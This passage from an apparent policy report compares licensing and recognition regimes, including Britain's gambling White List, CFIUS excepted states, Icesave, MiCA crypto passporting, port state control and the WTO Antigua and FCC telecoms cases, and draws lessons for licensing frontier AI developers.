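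| Where the operator has its equipment and is regulated | British licence to serve British customers, before November 2014 | Could it advertise in Britain? | British licence since November 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | Needed | Yes, with the licence | Needed |
| Malta (EU member) | Not needed | Yes | Needed |
| Gibraltar | Not needed | Yes | Needed |
| Isle of Man (White List) | Not needed | Yes | Needed |
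| Costa Rica (neither) | Not needed | No | Needed |

An operator in Costa Rica could therefore serve British customers lawfully but had trouble finding them, because it could not advertise and the business depends on television and sports advertising. The rule also gave British operators a reason to leave, since a company that moved its servers to Gibraltar no longer needed a British licence and could still advertise to the same customers.

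Many operators were abroad by the time Parliament reconsidered the rules. In *Pre-legislative scrutiny of the draft Gambling (Licensing and Advertising) Bill* (2013), a committee of MPs reported that operators without a British licence accounted for around 80% of online gambling in the United Kingdom. The licensing exemption can't explain all of this, because gambling taxes also depended on where the operator was based until 2014. Companies that moved abroad could therefore save tax as well as avoid the British regulator.

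### The 2014 Act and the operators' challenge

The reform took five years. The government and the Gambling Commission proposed in 2009 to require foreign operators to hold a British licence. According to UK Parliament's *Gambling evidence* (2013), a 2010 consultation also raised the possibility of a simpler procedure for adding countries to the White List. Parliament eventually abolished the list.

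The government argued mainly that the Gambling Commission needed more oversight of gambling by people in Britain. *Gambling*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing, describes a concern that operators had to report to the British regulator only if their own jurisdiction required it. Unusual bets can be the first sign that someone has fixed a match. If a Gibraltar company noticed such bets on an English football game, it held no British licence that the regulator could use to demand the information. Under the new Act, foreign operators must report suspicious betting by British customers and follow British rules on technical standards and social responsibility.

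The 2014 Act replaced the equipment test with a market-access rule. An operator needs a British licence if people use its service in Great Britain and it knows, or should know, that they do so or are likely to. A company that doesn't want a licence has to keep British customers off its website. The Act treats an operator in Gibraltar or Malta the same way as one in Costa Rica.

Gibraltar's operators went to court days before the Act was due to begin, and the government postponed the start from 1 October to 1 November 2014, according to Osborne Clarke (2014). The operators argued that the new licence unlawfully restricted their freedom under EU law to provide services, and was irrational and discriminatory. They also proposed "passporting" as an alternative, a term borrowed from the licences that let banks operate across European borders.

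Mr Justice Green rejected the challenge on 10 October. He called it a "clear cut case" and saw no reason to doubt Parliament's judgment that the licence would be effective, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Proportionality challenge to new gambling laws rejected* (2014). A Brick Court barrister had represented the government, but Blackstone Chambers, whose barristers represented the operators, reports the same result. The judge also found that passporting would not achieve the government's aims, according to the legal journal *Counsel*.

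The operators brought another case against a new gambling tax, which from December 2014 applied to bets by British customers wherever the operator was. In 2017 the EU's top court ruled that services from Gibraltar to the United Kingdom counted as trade within a single member state. SBC News (2017) pointed out that this badly weakened the operators' claim, because the EU's freedom to provide services protects trade between member states.

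### Unlicensed gambling since 2014

The operators' association had also predicted that the British regulator would find it difficult to hold companies outside the EU to account (SBC News, *GBGA would like to see EU legal framework for online gambling*, 2014). The association had lost a case and wanted a different system, but its concern was reasonable, because an operator that ignored the licence and had no staff or money in Britain would be hard to punish.

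Most of the large operators, including those in Gibraltar, stayed and applied for licences. By 2019 licensed online gambling earned £5.6 billion a year, 39% of the British gambling industry's revenue, according to the Gambling Commission. The licence did not drive the legal market away, but these figures leave out gambling on unlicensed sites.

Estimates of the illegal market are uncertain because its customers and operators have reasons to hide. In 2021 the accountants PwC estimated that unlicensed sites took roughly 2% of the money British customers staked online. The industry's trade body paid for the study while arguing that stricter rules would push gamblers to illegal sites, so it had no reason to want a low figure. The 2% is not comparable with the earlier 80%, because most of the operators without a British licence before 2014 were acting legally, often under a foreign regulator.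 The 2014 change brought those companies under British supervision, but no comparable earlier figure exists to show whether it increased or reduced illegal gambling.

### Excepted foreign states in American investment screening

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. Investors can complete most deals without its approval, so it doesn't run a general licensing regime, but it can impose conditions on a deal and the president can block one. A 2018 law extended its powers from takeovers to some minority investments and property purchases, and required advance notice of certain deals.

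The Treasury's regulations under that law, in force since February 2020, treat investors from "excepted foreign states" more leniently. The first three were Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, and New Zealand joined them in January 2022. All four belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States.

A country's place on this list was provisional at first. To keep it, the country had to satisfy the committee that it had a robust process for checking foreign investments for security risks, used that process effectively and coordinated with the United States. The Treasury extended the original deadline of February 2022 by a year. Australia and Canada passed in January 2022, and the United Kingdom and New Zealand passed by the new deadline. The committee can withdraw its approval if a country's screening deteriorates.

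The condition guards against the kind of detour buyers had used in Canada. If Britain did not screen investment, a Chinese company could buy a British firm and use it to acquire stakes in American technology companies. Screening gives British officials a chance to stop the first purchase. The United Kingdom brought its National Security and Investment Act fully into force in January 2022, between the American announcement and the deadline. The exemption may have added urgency, but British ministers had been consulting on such a law since 2017.

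To qualify, an investor's company must be registered in an excepted state and have its main place of business there or in the United States. At least 75% of its board members must be nationals of the United States or an excepted state, and so must any foreign investor who holds 10% or more of the company. A private equity fund in Toronto with a 15% Chinese shareholder would therefore fail. Further limits apply to total ownership, and an investor that had recently broken American sanctions or export rules would also fail.

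The benefit is also limited. Qualifying investors don't have to notify the committee in advance, and their minority investments and most of their property purchases are exempt from review. But the committee can still review takeovers, such as a qualifying British company buying an American frontier developer outright.

It is hard to judge how well this exemption has worked because exempt investors don't file, so the committee can't publish a count of their deals. Canadian and British investors have continued to file many deals voluntarily, partly because the committee can still review takeovers and clearance protects a deal from being reopened later. No excepted state is known to have lost its status.

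### Why some exemptions lasted

Where exemptions are still in force, the exempting country kept some power after granting them. Anyone re-exporting exempt arms from Canada, Australia or the United Kingdom still needs American approval, and CFIUS can still review a takeover by a British company. Britain kept no such power over individual foreign gambling operators. They held no Gambling Commission licence that could be suspended, and ministers could act against them only by taking their whole territory off the White List.

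The surviving exemptions involve checks on the recipient as well as the country. Canada's exemption lacked a proper check on recipients until 2001, when the register of buyers opened. The British rules were based only on where an operator kept its equipment and who regulated it, both of which an online company could easily change.

The size of the exemption also mattered. The arms exemption covered trade with one neighbour, while exports to every other destination still needed a licence. In Britain, the equipment test and the right to advertise together left the licence covering about a fifth of the online market, so the government could no longer use it to protect most of the people Parliament had created it for.

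Money and diplomacy may explain the difference in outcome as much as the design of the exemptions does. Britain could expect tax revenue from gambling operators once it stopped favouring their location, and it risked little by offending those in Gibraltar. Ending the Canadian exemption would have disrupted American arms manufacturers and a close military alliance, so Washington had good reason to repair the exemption instead.

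These are only four exemptions, created by two governments, and most of the countries that benefited were close allies. The newer ones have also had little time to fail. The Canadian exemption lasted 45 years before the United States narrowed it, whereas the AUKUS exemption is just over two years old and the one for excepted foreign states is less than seven. Violations may also have gone undetected, because an exemption removes the application that might have alerted an official.

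The arms cases may also make exemptions look easier to police than they would be for AI. Officials seized or intercepted goods in at least 11 of the 19 Canadian cases. They could do so because the goods had to physically cross a border, whereas someone who receives model weights under an exemption can copy them and send them on over the internet.

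## What happens when a country relies on another country's licence?

A country that accepts a foreign licence saves its own regulator work and lets foreign firms into its market quickly, but its residents then depend on a regulator it doesn't control. In 2008 an Icelandic bank failed while holding the savings of several hundred thousand British and Dutch customers, and the British and Dutch governments had to compensate them. EU countries now disagree about whether they can trust each other's licences for crypto-asset firms. Relying on foreign licences has worked better in shipping, because any port can inspect a foreign ship and hold it until the owner fixes any defects, though ports can't inspect a tanker that never calls there.

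No country is known to recognise another's licence for frontier AI developers. The crypto and shipping rules described here are in force, but the EU has changed the banking rules since 2008.

### What the host country gains and gives up

If country C recognises a licence that country A has given Tarn, the invented AI developer, A is the home country and C is the host. C's regulator has no file on Tarn and can't revoke the licence.

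A country that relies on another country's licence avoids repeating work the other has already done. Without this recognition, a developer releasing a model in 30 countries might face 30 examinations of the same model, each needing specialists whom few governments employ. A small host country may get better supervision from a large neighbour's regulator than it could provide itself. Recognition also lets smaller firms enter more markets and stops a host country from using slow licensing to protect local companies.

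The licensing country's regulator may have little reason to be strict with a firm whose customers mostly live elsewhere. If the regulator is lax, the country relying on the licence is safe only if it can discover the problem and has the power to act before its residents are harmed.

### Icesave: an Icelandic licence in Britain and the Netherlands

Iceland is outside the EU but belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), which follows EU banking rules. The EFTA Court's *Judgment of the Court* (2013) quotes a 1994 directive on deposit insurance, which said that a bank's branch needed no authorisation from the host country because the bank's single authorisation was valid wherever EU banking rules applied and its home regulator would monitor its solvency.

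Landsbanki, one of Iceland's three main banks, used this right to offer online savings accounts called Icesave to British savers through a branch from October 2006. Worried British customers rushed to withdraw money between February and April 2008. On 29 May, Landsbanki began taking deposits in the Netherlands under the same Icelandic licence. When the bank failed that October, about 340,000 savers in the two countries had roughly €6.7 billion in Icesave accounts.

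The Special Investigation Commission, which Iceland's parliament set up after the crash, confirmed that the Icelandic regulator, the FME, was responsible for supervising the foreign branches. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) had some say over the cash the London branch kept for withdrawals, but it could not overrule the FME on whether the bank as a whole was sound.

The case of Kaupthing, another Icelandic bank, shows that information alone was not enough for the FSA to act. A former chief executive of a British bank that Kaupthing later bought told the FSA that Kaupthing's accounts and management looked strange. The FSA replied that it would not interfere with a bank supervised by Iceland's regulator, according to Bridging & Commercial's *FSA branded 'impotent' by MPs*. A committee of MPs blamed this "impotence" on the FSA's lack of jurisdiction.

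Britain could have gained control if Landsbanki had turned its British branch into a subsidiary, a separate company with its own British licence. Professional Adviser's *Iceland 'missed chance' to protect UK Icesave depositors* reports that the FSA and Landsbanki considered this, but Landsbanki rejected it. The Special Investigation Commission found that the idea came up only in 2008, although the Icelandic banks had been collecting deposits through foreign branches since 2006.

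Iceland had reasons to let the branches grow. They brought foreign money to banks that had become several times larger than the national economy, and the savers at risk could not vote in Icelandic elections. Icelandic law also required the country's guarantee fund to hold only 1% of the deposits it guaranteed, so if a bank with 30% of those deposits failed, the fund could cover about a thirtieth of that bank's deposits.

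### Who paid the Icesave savers

On 3 October 2008 the FSA issued a notice that in effect froze the London branch's assets. The Icesave websites stopped working three days later, and the FME took control of Landsbanki on 7 October. The next day the British government formally froze the bank's assets under an anti-terrorism law. Britain had emergency powers, but it used them when the bank was already failing. These powers could keep assets in Britain for creditors but could not make the bank solvent.

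Iceland moved its domestic customers' deposits into a new state-created bank later that month. The British and Dutch accounts stayed in the failed one.

Britain and the Netherlands were exposed partly because they had insured deposits in a bank whose solvency they did not supervise. Iceland's fund was supposed to cover roughly the first €20,000 per saver, and Landsbanki had joined the British and Dutch insurance schemes to cover more. In late 2008 the British government paid retail savers in full, and the Dutch government paid up to €100,000 each. A Dutch saver with €60,000 got everything back from a Dutch authority, including the roughly €20,000 that Iceland's fund owed. A Dutch saver with €150,000 had to claim the remaining €50,000 from the failed bank.

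Britain and the Netherlands then asked Iceland to repay the guaranteed minimum. Icelandic voters rejected repayment agreements in referendums in 2010 and 2011. The EFTA Surveillance Authority, which monitors whether Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein follow EEA rules, took Iceland to the EFTA Court. The court dismissed the case on 28 January 2013. Its press release, the EFTA Court's *Application of the EFTA Surveillance Authority in the case of Icesave dismissed* (2013), gives its answers to the three claims:

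- **Iceland had to ensure payment.** The directive required states to set up a guarantee scheme. It did not oblige them to make sure savers were paid in a banking crisis as large as Iceland's.
- **The guarantee scheme discriminated against foreign savers.** Iceland had moved the domestic deposits before the scheme's duties began, so the scheme had never applied to them.
- **Iceland broke the general ban on discrimination by nationality.** The Surveillance Authority had asked only whether Iceland had to pay foreign savers the minimum, and the court found that the ban created no such specific duty.

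The court's ruling meant that a host country could rely on a home country's licence and guarantee scheme and still have no claim against the home government when both failed. The court did not decide that Iceland had treated foreign savers equally.

Landsbanki's remaining assets still had to go towards reimbursing the two host governments, according to IceNews' *Iceland cleared of all claims in Icesave dispute* (2013). The bank's estate finished paying these priority claims in January 2016. The governments recovered most of their money, but they carried the risk for more than seven years, and the amount they recovered depended on how much the bank's assets sold for.

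The EU has since reduced its reliance on national regulators. The European Central Bank has directly supervised the largest banks in the euro area since November 2014, so a Dutch customer of a big German bank no longer depends on German officials alone.

### Crypto licences from Malta

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has applied in full since 30 December 2024. A crypto exchange licensed by the regulator of the member state where it is based can serve customers in all 27 member states. Firms already in business had until 1 July 2026 at the latest to get a licence or stop (CoinGeek, *EU regulator clarifies expectations ahead of MiCA deadline*, 2026). A firm outside the EU can't rely on its own country's licence, and may serve EU customers only if they approach it unprompted.

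MiCA gives the home country most of the benefit of a licence and little of the risk. When an exchange moves to Malta, the country gains fees, jobs and tax revenue, but only about one in 800 EU residents lives there. Malta and Luxembourg became popular places to apply, and Malta attracted the large exchanges OKX and Crypto.com, according to CoinGeek's *ECB backs centralized oversight of major crypto firms*. The president of France's financial markets regulator called regulators' competition for crypto firms a "race to the bottom".

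In April 2025 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, decided to review how Malta had licensed one crypto firm. Hogan Lovells' *MiCA CASP authorisations* notes that ESMA never named the firm. The results, released on 10 July, found that the Maltese regulator, the MFSA, had good resources and was engaged in supervision but needed to assess applications better, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA peer review of CASP authorisation and supervision in Malta* (2025). *ESMA Reviews Malta's CASP Licensing, Flags Gaps in Crypto Oversight* (Sikder, 2025) reports that the MFSA had licensed a firm while some issues remained unresolved.

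The MFSA (2025) welcomed the review as confirmation that it was "largely meeting expectations". That can be true of its work overall even though it licensed this firm too early. A review of one firm in one country also can't show whether Malta is more lenient than France or Germany. According to A&O Shearman's *ESMA peer review report issuing CASP oversight recommendations under MiCAR* (2025), ESMA addressed some recommendations to every national regulator, which suggests that it did not consider the weaknesses unique to Malta.

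The case shows how little a host regulator can see. French customers could use the firm from the day Malta licensed it, even though the French regulator had no part in the decision. Under MiCA, a host regulator that suspects wrongdoing must first notify the home regulator and ESMA. It can act against the firm only if the problem continues despite the home regulator's measures.

### The proposal to move crypto licences to ESMA

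In September 2025 the French, Italian and Austrian regulators jointly called for ESMA to supervise the most important crypto firms directly. The French regulator also hinted that it might try to block some firms with licences from other member states. If it did, other regulators might follow, and firms could again need approval from each country.

The European Commission's proposal goes further than the three regulators' call. It would give ESMA the power to license, monitor and punish all crypto-asset service providers except banks, which would stay under banking supervision. The ECB backed the plan in April 2026. Malta opposed it and suggested that other countries were jealous of its success in attracting firms. Both sides have interests at stake, since Malta could lose business, and regulators in Paris or Vienna currently have to answer to local customers for decisions made by Malta's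 regulator.

The ECB repeated its support on 18 November 2026. Member states and the European Parliament were still negotiating, and the rules had not changed, according to CryptoDesk's *La BCE veut placer les grandes plateformes crypto sous la supervision* (2026). Mondaq's *Response To The European Commission's Consultation On The Review Of MiCA* (2026) reports that ESMA had proposed its own amendments in September to stop national regulators from applying MiCA differently, but the division of powers remained undecided.

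Central supervision by the European Securities and Markets Authority would remove much of the home country's incentive to be lenient, because the authority is responsible for protecting customers across the EU. The EU can centralise supervision only because its members share a legislature and courts. If Japan and the United States, for example, recognised each other's AI licences, they would have no equivalent body to take over supervision.

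### How ships choose their regulator

Every merchant ship sails under a country's flag, and international law makes that country responsible for controlling the ship. Closed registries accept only ships with ties to the country, for example through the owner or crew. Open registries accept foreign owners, according to *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters* by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. A Greek owner can therefore register a ship in Liberia or Panama without moving any part of the business there.

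A ship registry earns fees from each ship, and an owner who finds one registry too strict can move to another. The British gambling list gave operators a similar choice of regulator. Many flag states also let private companies carry out safety surveys for them, and the shipowner usually pays the company.

The difference is that a port doesn't have to trust the result. When a ship arrives, the port country's inspectors can check its certificates, equipment and crew conditions. They can detain the ship until the owner fixes serious faults, and can ban it from returning after repeated detentions. This is called port state control. In Europe and the North Atlantic, 27 maritime authorities coordinate it under an agreement called the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, or Paris MoU. (Russia was a member until its suspension in 2022.)

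Inspectors rely on treaties that set common standards for safety, pollution and working conditions. A flag state might try to attract owners by refusing to join one of these treaties, but the "no more favourable treatment" clause removes this advantage. In MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, the clause requires members to apply the treaty's requirements to ships from non-member countries as necessary, so that those ships don't get better treatment. If a tanker registered in a country outside MARPOL enters Rotterdam, Dutch inspectors can hold it to the same pollution standards as a Norwegian one.

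The clause applies without the flag state's consent because the ship has entered the port country's territory. It is the opposite of a jurisdictional exemption, since a ship must meet the port's standards whatever its nationality.

### What the inspections found

Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) sorts flags by their ships' detention records over three years. The good performers are on a white list, the worst on a black list and the rest on a grey list. The percentages here come from adding up the figures for each flag:

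| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White list (40 flags) | 45,218 | 1,439 | 3.2% |
| Grey list (19 flags) | 1,677 | 101 | 6.0% |
| Black list (10 flags) | 2,424 | 397 | 16.4% |
| Norway (white) | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% |
| Marshall Islands (white) | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% |
| Liberia (white) | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% |
| Panama (white) | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% |
| Cameroon (black) | 138 | 44 | 31.9% |

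The gap between the lists is partly automatic, because detentions decide which list a flag is on. The Paris MoU treats a 7% detention rate as acceptable and allows for chance. Togo's ships, for example, had 213 inspections, so its limit for the black list was:

213 × 0.07 + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(213 × 0.07 × 0.93) ≈ 22 detentions

Open ship registries are not necessarily lenient. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands run the largest ones, and all three are on the white list. Large registries have a reason to keep standards high, because a poor record brings more inspections and delays for all their customers.

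The lists let ports rely on foreign supervision only as far as experience supports it. A ship can qualify as low-risk, and so face fewer inspections, only if its flag state is on the white list and has undergone an IMO audit. Ships under black-list flags accounted for about 5% of the inspections in the table's three lists but 34 of the 45 bans issued in those years.

The records of private surveyors vary even more than those of flag states. In 18,350 inspections of ships certified by DNV, a large Norwegian surveyor, inspectors linked 26 detentions to DNV's failures. For the smallest surveyors, which the Paris MoU groups together as "other", they linked 35 detentions to surveyor failures in only 342 inspections.

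Port inspections have not eliminated bad ships. The overall detention rate was 4.18% in 2025, higher than before the pandemic, and the Paris MoU could not identify a single cause.

### Tankers with false flags

Port state control depends on the ship coming into port. The Paris MoU warns that some substandard ships now pass through its members' coastal waters without stopping, so its inspectors never see them. Many belong to the "shadow fleet", tankers that carry Russian or Iranian oil despite sanctions.

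Some of these tankers have no valid registration. *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the IMO's database listed 587 ships with false flags in November 2026, up from 529 in April, and that nearly 40 countries had reported misuse of their flags. Criminals set up fake registries with convincing websites, and some ships claim to be registered in countries that have no international registry. In the first nine months of 2025, falsely flagged shadow tankers carried 11 million tonnes of oil worth $5.4 billion, according to Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air figures cited in *IMO Passes Major Reform of Ship Registration Process* (The Maritime Executive, 2026).

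A false flag doesn't fully protect a ship, because the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a warship board a vessel on the high seas if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that it has no nationality. But the power to board a ship is separate from the power to detain it. EU forces boarded the tanker Midag in the Mediterranean on 13 November 2026, confirmed that its flag was false and let it sail on, according to The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026). gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) reports that EU forces released another stateless tanker after boarding it in the Arabian Sea on 1 December.

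Countries acting under their own laws have gone further. France stopped one tanker in January 2026 and released it after its owner paid several million euros in fines, and Sweden detained two ships in March (The Maritime Executive, *French Navy Stops Sanctioned Shadow Fleet Tanker Sailing Under False Flag*, 2026). The United States went to court to seize two tankers with about 4 million barrels of Iranian oil (Tua, *U.S. Boardings Neutralize Iranian Regime’s Shadow Fleet*, 2026).

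Pressure on a flag state, the country where a ship is registered, can also help. In June 2026, Cameroon struck about 35 ships off its registry after European diplomats had pressed it to tighten the registry. *Russia’s Shadow Fleet Meets British Enforcement* (Morgan, 2026) reports that one of them, the tanker Smyrtos, then sailed into the English Channel without a valid flag, and that British forces boarded and held it. Britain could act more easily because the ship no longer had Cameroon's protection.

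### What a host would need to keep for AI

The three systems leave the host country with very different powers:

| System | Why the home regulator may be lenient | What the host can find out | What the host can do before harm occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic bank branches, 2008 | Growth helped the home economy, while the savers lived abroad | Warnings, but no right to judge the whole bank | Little until the bank was failing |
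| Crypto firms under MiCA | Fees and jobs at home, while most customers live abroad | What the home regulator and ESMA share | Act after notifying the home regulator, if the problem continues |
| Ships entering port | Registration fees, and owners who can change flags | The ship's actual condition | Detain or ban the ship |

A country that recognised foreign AI licences could copy the port's approach by keeping the right to test each model before release and to block its sale. Its testers could examine a model's behaviour without relying on the home regulator. They would find it harder to check how well the developer protects its weights from theft or what it does with unreleased models, because that evidence is in the home country. The recognising country would need the right to see the home regulator's files on those subjects.

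A country that relies on another country's licence would need to check more than the quality of the foreign regulator. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) considered the Maltese regulator well resourced but still found fault with how it had licensed a particular firm. This also matters for proposals to certify whole jurisdictions for AI.

AI also lacks the shared standards and the fixed checkpoint that make port inspections work. Ship inspectors apply detailed treaty standards that most flag states have accepted, but no treaty sets a safety standard for frontier models. A host country that blocked a model would have to use its own standard, and the home country could suspect it of protecting local developers. Port inspectors can also only check ships that enter port, and an open-weight model can reach the host's residents without stopping anywhere for inspection.

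## What happens when licences favour domestic firms over foreign ones?

A government that licenses foreign developers but exempts its own has to explain why the same danger is acceptable in a local product. The United States could not do this for online gambling, so it lost part of a World Trade Organization (WTO) case in 2005. Antigua and Barbuda, which brought the case, gained very little from winning. Trade rules had more effect on American telecoms licences. In 1997 the United States dropped a demanding entry test for most foreign carriers because of a new WTO agreement, although it later excluded several Chinese carriers on security grounds.

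The gambling rulings and telecoms decisions are real, but the AI clauses tested against trade law at the end are invented.

### Antigua's complaint about online gambling

In March 2003, Antigua and Barbuda complained that American law shut its online betting companies out of the United States. The country had about 69,000 people at the time, according to *The WTO Internet Gambling Dispute*. The complaint relied on the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), a treaty in which each WTO member lists the service markets it will open to the others.

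The case came to depend on three federal laws: the Wire Act, the Travel Act and the Illegal Gambling Business Act. Public Citizen, an American advocacy group, points out that all three are anti-racketeering laws that predate both internet gambling and US membership of the WTO. Congress did not write them to protect American websites from Antiguan competitors.

The US government replied that it had never agreed to open its gambling market, and repeated the argument in the Office of the US Trade Representative's *Appellant Submission of the United States of America*. The United States had listed "other recreational services (except sporting)" among the services it would open, and the government said that "sporting" included gambling. The Appellate Body, which hears appeals in WTO disputes, disagreed in April 2005. In findings published by the WTO, it also treated a ban on remote gambling as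 a limit on the number of suppliers, in effect a quota of zero.

### How horse racing weakened the American defence

The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) lets a country depart from its commitments if a measure is necessary to protect public morals or maintain public order. In its dispute with Antigua, the United States argued that remote gambling encouraged organised crime, money laundering and betting by children. The WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the three US laws restricting remote gambling were necessary, and it overturned a lower panel's view that the United States should have consulted Antigua first.

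But a country using this exception must not practise "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where like conditions prevail". The Interstate Horseracing Act of 1978 made it hard for the United States to show that it met this condition. After an amendment in 2000, the Act appeared to allow Americans to bet on horse races by telephone or online where the states involved permitted it. A resident of Ohio could seemingly bet on a Kentucky race through an American website, while an Antiguan website that took the same bet risked prosecution.

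The US government argued that the older criminal laws still banned remote bets on horses, whoever took them. The Appellate Body did not decide whether this was right. It found that the United States had not met its burden of proof, so the defence failed for those bets.

Antigua's evidence about enforcement was less successful. The lower panel had faulted the United States for being unable to justify its treatment of three American betting companies, TVG, Capital OTB and Xpressbet.com, but the Appellate Body reversed that finding. The wording of the Horseracing Act therefore damaged the US defence more than the government's record of prosecutions did.

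Both sides claimed victory. According to the Los Angeles Times (2005), Antigua's lawyer said his side had won "on all the major points", while the acting US Trade Representative said the United States could keep its restrictions if it clarified its law.

### What the $21 million award achieved

The United States did not change the three laws. USTR's *U.S. Answers to Questions from the Panel* (2006) argued that the United States could comply by supplying the proof it had failed to give the first time. Two months earlier, Congress had banned processing payments for illegal online gambling, but the ban did not cover bets that the Horseracing Act allowed. On 30 March 2007, a WTO compliance panel found that the United States had still not complied.

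The parties then argued about how far Antigua could retaliate. Antigua claimed losses of $3.4 billion a year, and the United States put them at $500,000. On 21 December 2007 the arbitrators settled on $21 million. This was lower than Antigua's figure mainly because a majority of the arbitrators assumed that the United States could have complied by opening only remote betting on horse races, and concluded that Antigua had lost only its likely share of that market.

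WTO arbitrators limit how much trade the winning country may restrict in return. They don't order annual compensation, although Palmedo, on a website about intellectual property, describes the award that way. Antigua's right to restrict trade was hard to use because import duties on American goods would have raised prices for Antiguans without much affecting the US economy. The arbitrators therefore let Antigua suspend its obligations on American intellectual property. It could, for example, allow a local company to sell American films without paying their owners, up to the annual limit.

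WTO members authorised this retaliation in January 2013, but Antigua is not known to have retaliated. CARICOM, the Caribbean regional organisation, carried a report that Antigua would keep raising the dispute in Geneva. Palmedo reports that the United States neither paid anything nor changed its law, and that Antigua put its total losses above $250 million, about twelve times the annual award. In January 2025 the Antiguan government said a settlement might take "another generation", according to Jamaica Observer's *Antigua believes another generation will be needed to settle WTO dispute* (2025).

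The case led the United States to announce in May 2007 that it would withdraw its commitment on gambling, which GATS permits if the country compensates other members. It then negotiated compensation with larger trading partners, including the EU, Canada and Japan, which could have retaliated on a scale that Antigua could not.

Antigua might have gained nothing even if the United States had fully complied with the WTO ruling, because it could have ended the discrimination by banning domestic remote betting too. Similarly, a country that exempts its own AI developers could end the exemption by requiring every developer to hold a licence, as Britain did for gambling operators in 2014, without admitting any more foreign firms.

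### The telecoms test of 1995

Section 214 of the Communications Act of 1934, which is still in force, requires a telecoms carrier in the United States to have a licence, in the form of a certificate from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), before it operates a line.

In 1995 the FCC added a test for foreign carriers with market power at home. Such a carrier could serve the route between the United States and its own country only if American carriers had "effective competitive opportunities" there. FCC's *Reform of Rules and Policies on Foreign Carrier Entry* (2014) sets out what an applicant had to show:

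- American carriers could legally enter its home market.
- They could connect to the local network on reasonable and equal terms.
- The country had safeguards against anticompetitive conduct and an effective regulator to enforce them.

The FCC wanted this test partly because a foreign monopoly that owned an American subsidiary could connect the subsidiary's calls promptly and delay those of its rivals. The FCC also wanted to press foreign governments to open their markets to American companies, and only a handful had done so by 1995.

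The test allowed exceptions. When France Telecom and Deutsche Telekom sought an alliance with the American carrier Sprint, the FCC found that neither France nor Germany offered American carriers effective opportunities. It let the deal proceed anyway because of other benefits to the public.

### The open door of 1997

In February 1997, 69 governments agreed at the WTO to open their basic telecoms markets, which together made up 95% of the world total. That November, the FCC stopped applying its test to carriers from WTO members. *Foreign Participation in the U.S. Telecommunications Market* (1997) replaced the test for these carriers with a presumption that their entry raised no competition concern serious enough to justify refusal, though opponents could try to prove otherwise. Carriers from outside the WTO still had to pass the test, partly because the FCC hoped this would encourage their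 governments to join.

The change also burdened some American companies. GATS obliged the United States to treat investments by carriers from WTO members at least as favourably as those by domestic carriers, and the FCC had found it increasingly difficult to define a "U.S. carrier". The FCC therefore extended the old test to American companies that controlled a dominant carrier in a country outside the WTO, so the test now applied to owners of any nationality.

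Trade commitments changed this licence without a lawsuit, but they did not do the same for gambling, even after several rulings. The reason is probably that the United States had more to gain from changing this licence. American carriers wanted to enter the markets that other governments were opening in exchange, whereas Antigua had little to offer.

WTO membership grew from 132 to 159 over the following years, and the countries still outside produced only about 1% of world output. The FCC abolished the test in April 2014, having needed it only eight times in 19 years. It had also learned that a small country could have a fairly open market without the elaborate regulatory system the test required.

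### The exclusion of Chinese carriers

The 1997 presumption never covered national security. *China Unicom (Americas) Operations Limited v. Federal Communications Commission* (Collins and Bea, 2024) recounts that the FCC expected security concerns to be "quite rare" and said it would defer to the government's security agencies. The FCC admitted China Telecom in 2001 and the predecessors of China Unicom's American subsidiary in 2002.

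China Mobile applied to the FCC in 2011. In 2018 the security agencies recommended refusing the application because the company's ownership left it open to "exploitation, influence, and control" by the Chinese government. The FCC agreed in 2019, according to the D.C. Circuit (2023), a federal appeals court in Washington. The FCC then reviewed the carriers it had already admitted. It revoked China Telecom's permissions in November 2021 and those of China Unicom, Pacific Networks and ComNet in 2022.

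Appeals courts upheld all the revocations. China Telecom argued that the FCC was only speculating about what the company might do. The court rejected this argument in *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (Edwards, 2022). The company had not disputed that the Chinese government ultimately owned it, or that its equipment could monitor and misroute American traffic. It had also broken promises it made in 2007 to protect American records and to notify US agencies of certain applications. Either ground was enough to justify revocation. The court relied only on unclassified evidence and held that the company had no right to a live hearing.

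China Unicom also disputed whether the FCC could revoke certificates at all, because the 1934 Act lets the agency issue them but does not mention revoking them. Judge Collins, writing for the majority, held that the power to issue a certificate implied the power to revoke it. Judge Bea dissented and would have restored China Unicom's certificates. Lawmakers drafting an AI licence could avoid this dispute by stating the power to revoke in the statute.

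The courts did not rule that the FCC may exclude a company for its nationality alone. In both cases the FCC also had evidence about the company's own conduct and had considered what the company could do with its access. But incorporation in the United States gave no protection. China Unicom's subsidiary was a California corporation headquartered in Virginia, and the FCC traced its ownership through three layers to the Chinese state.

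Affiliates of the excluded carriers kept the blanket permission to provide domestic services that the FCC gives every carrier. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats in Domestic Telecommunications Service* (2026) proposed in April to take that permission away from companies on a security list and from their affiliates. The FCC generally treats companies as affiliates if they have an ownership link of 10% or more. For undersea cables, the FCC has already reversed the 1997 approach. Since 2025 it has presumed that a company controlled by a "foreign adversary" is unqualified for a licence unless the company proves otherwise.

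The exclusions continued on 30 October 2026, when HKT, a Hong Kong carrier linked to China Unicom, agreed to end its American services by September 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Hong Kong telecom company agrees to halt US operations under pressure*. In return, the FCC dropped a revocation case that might have made more of the agency's evidence public.

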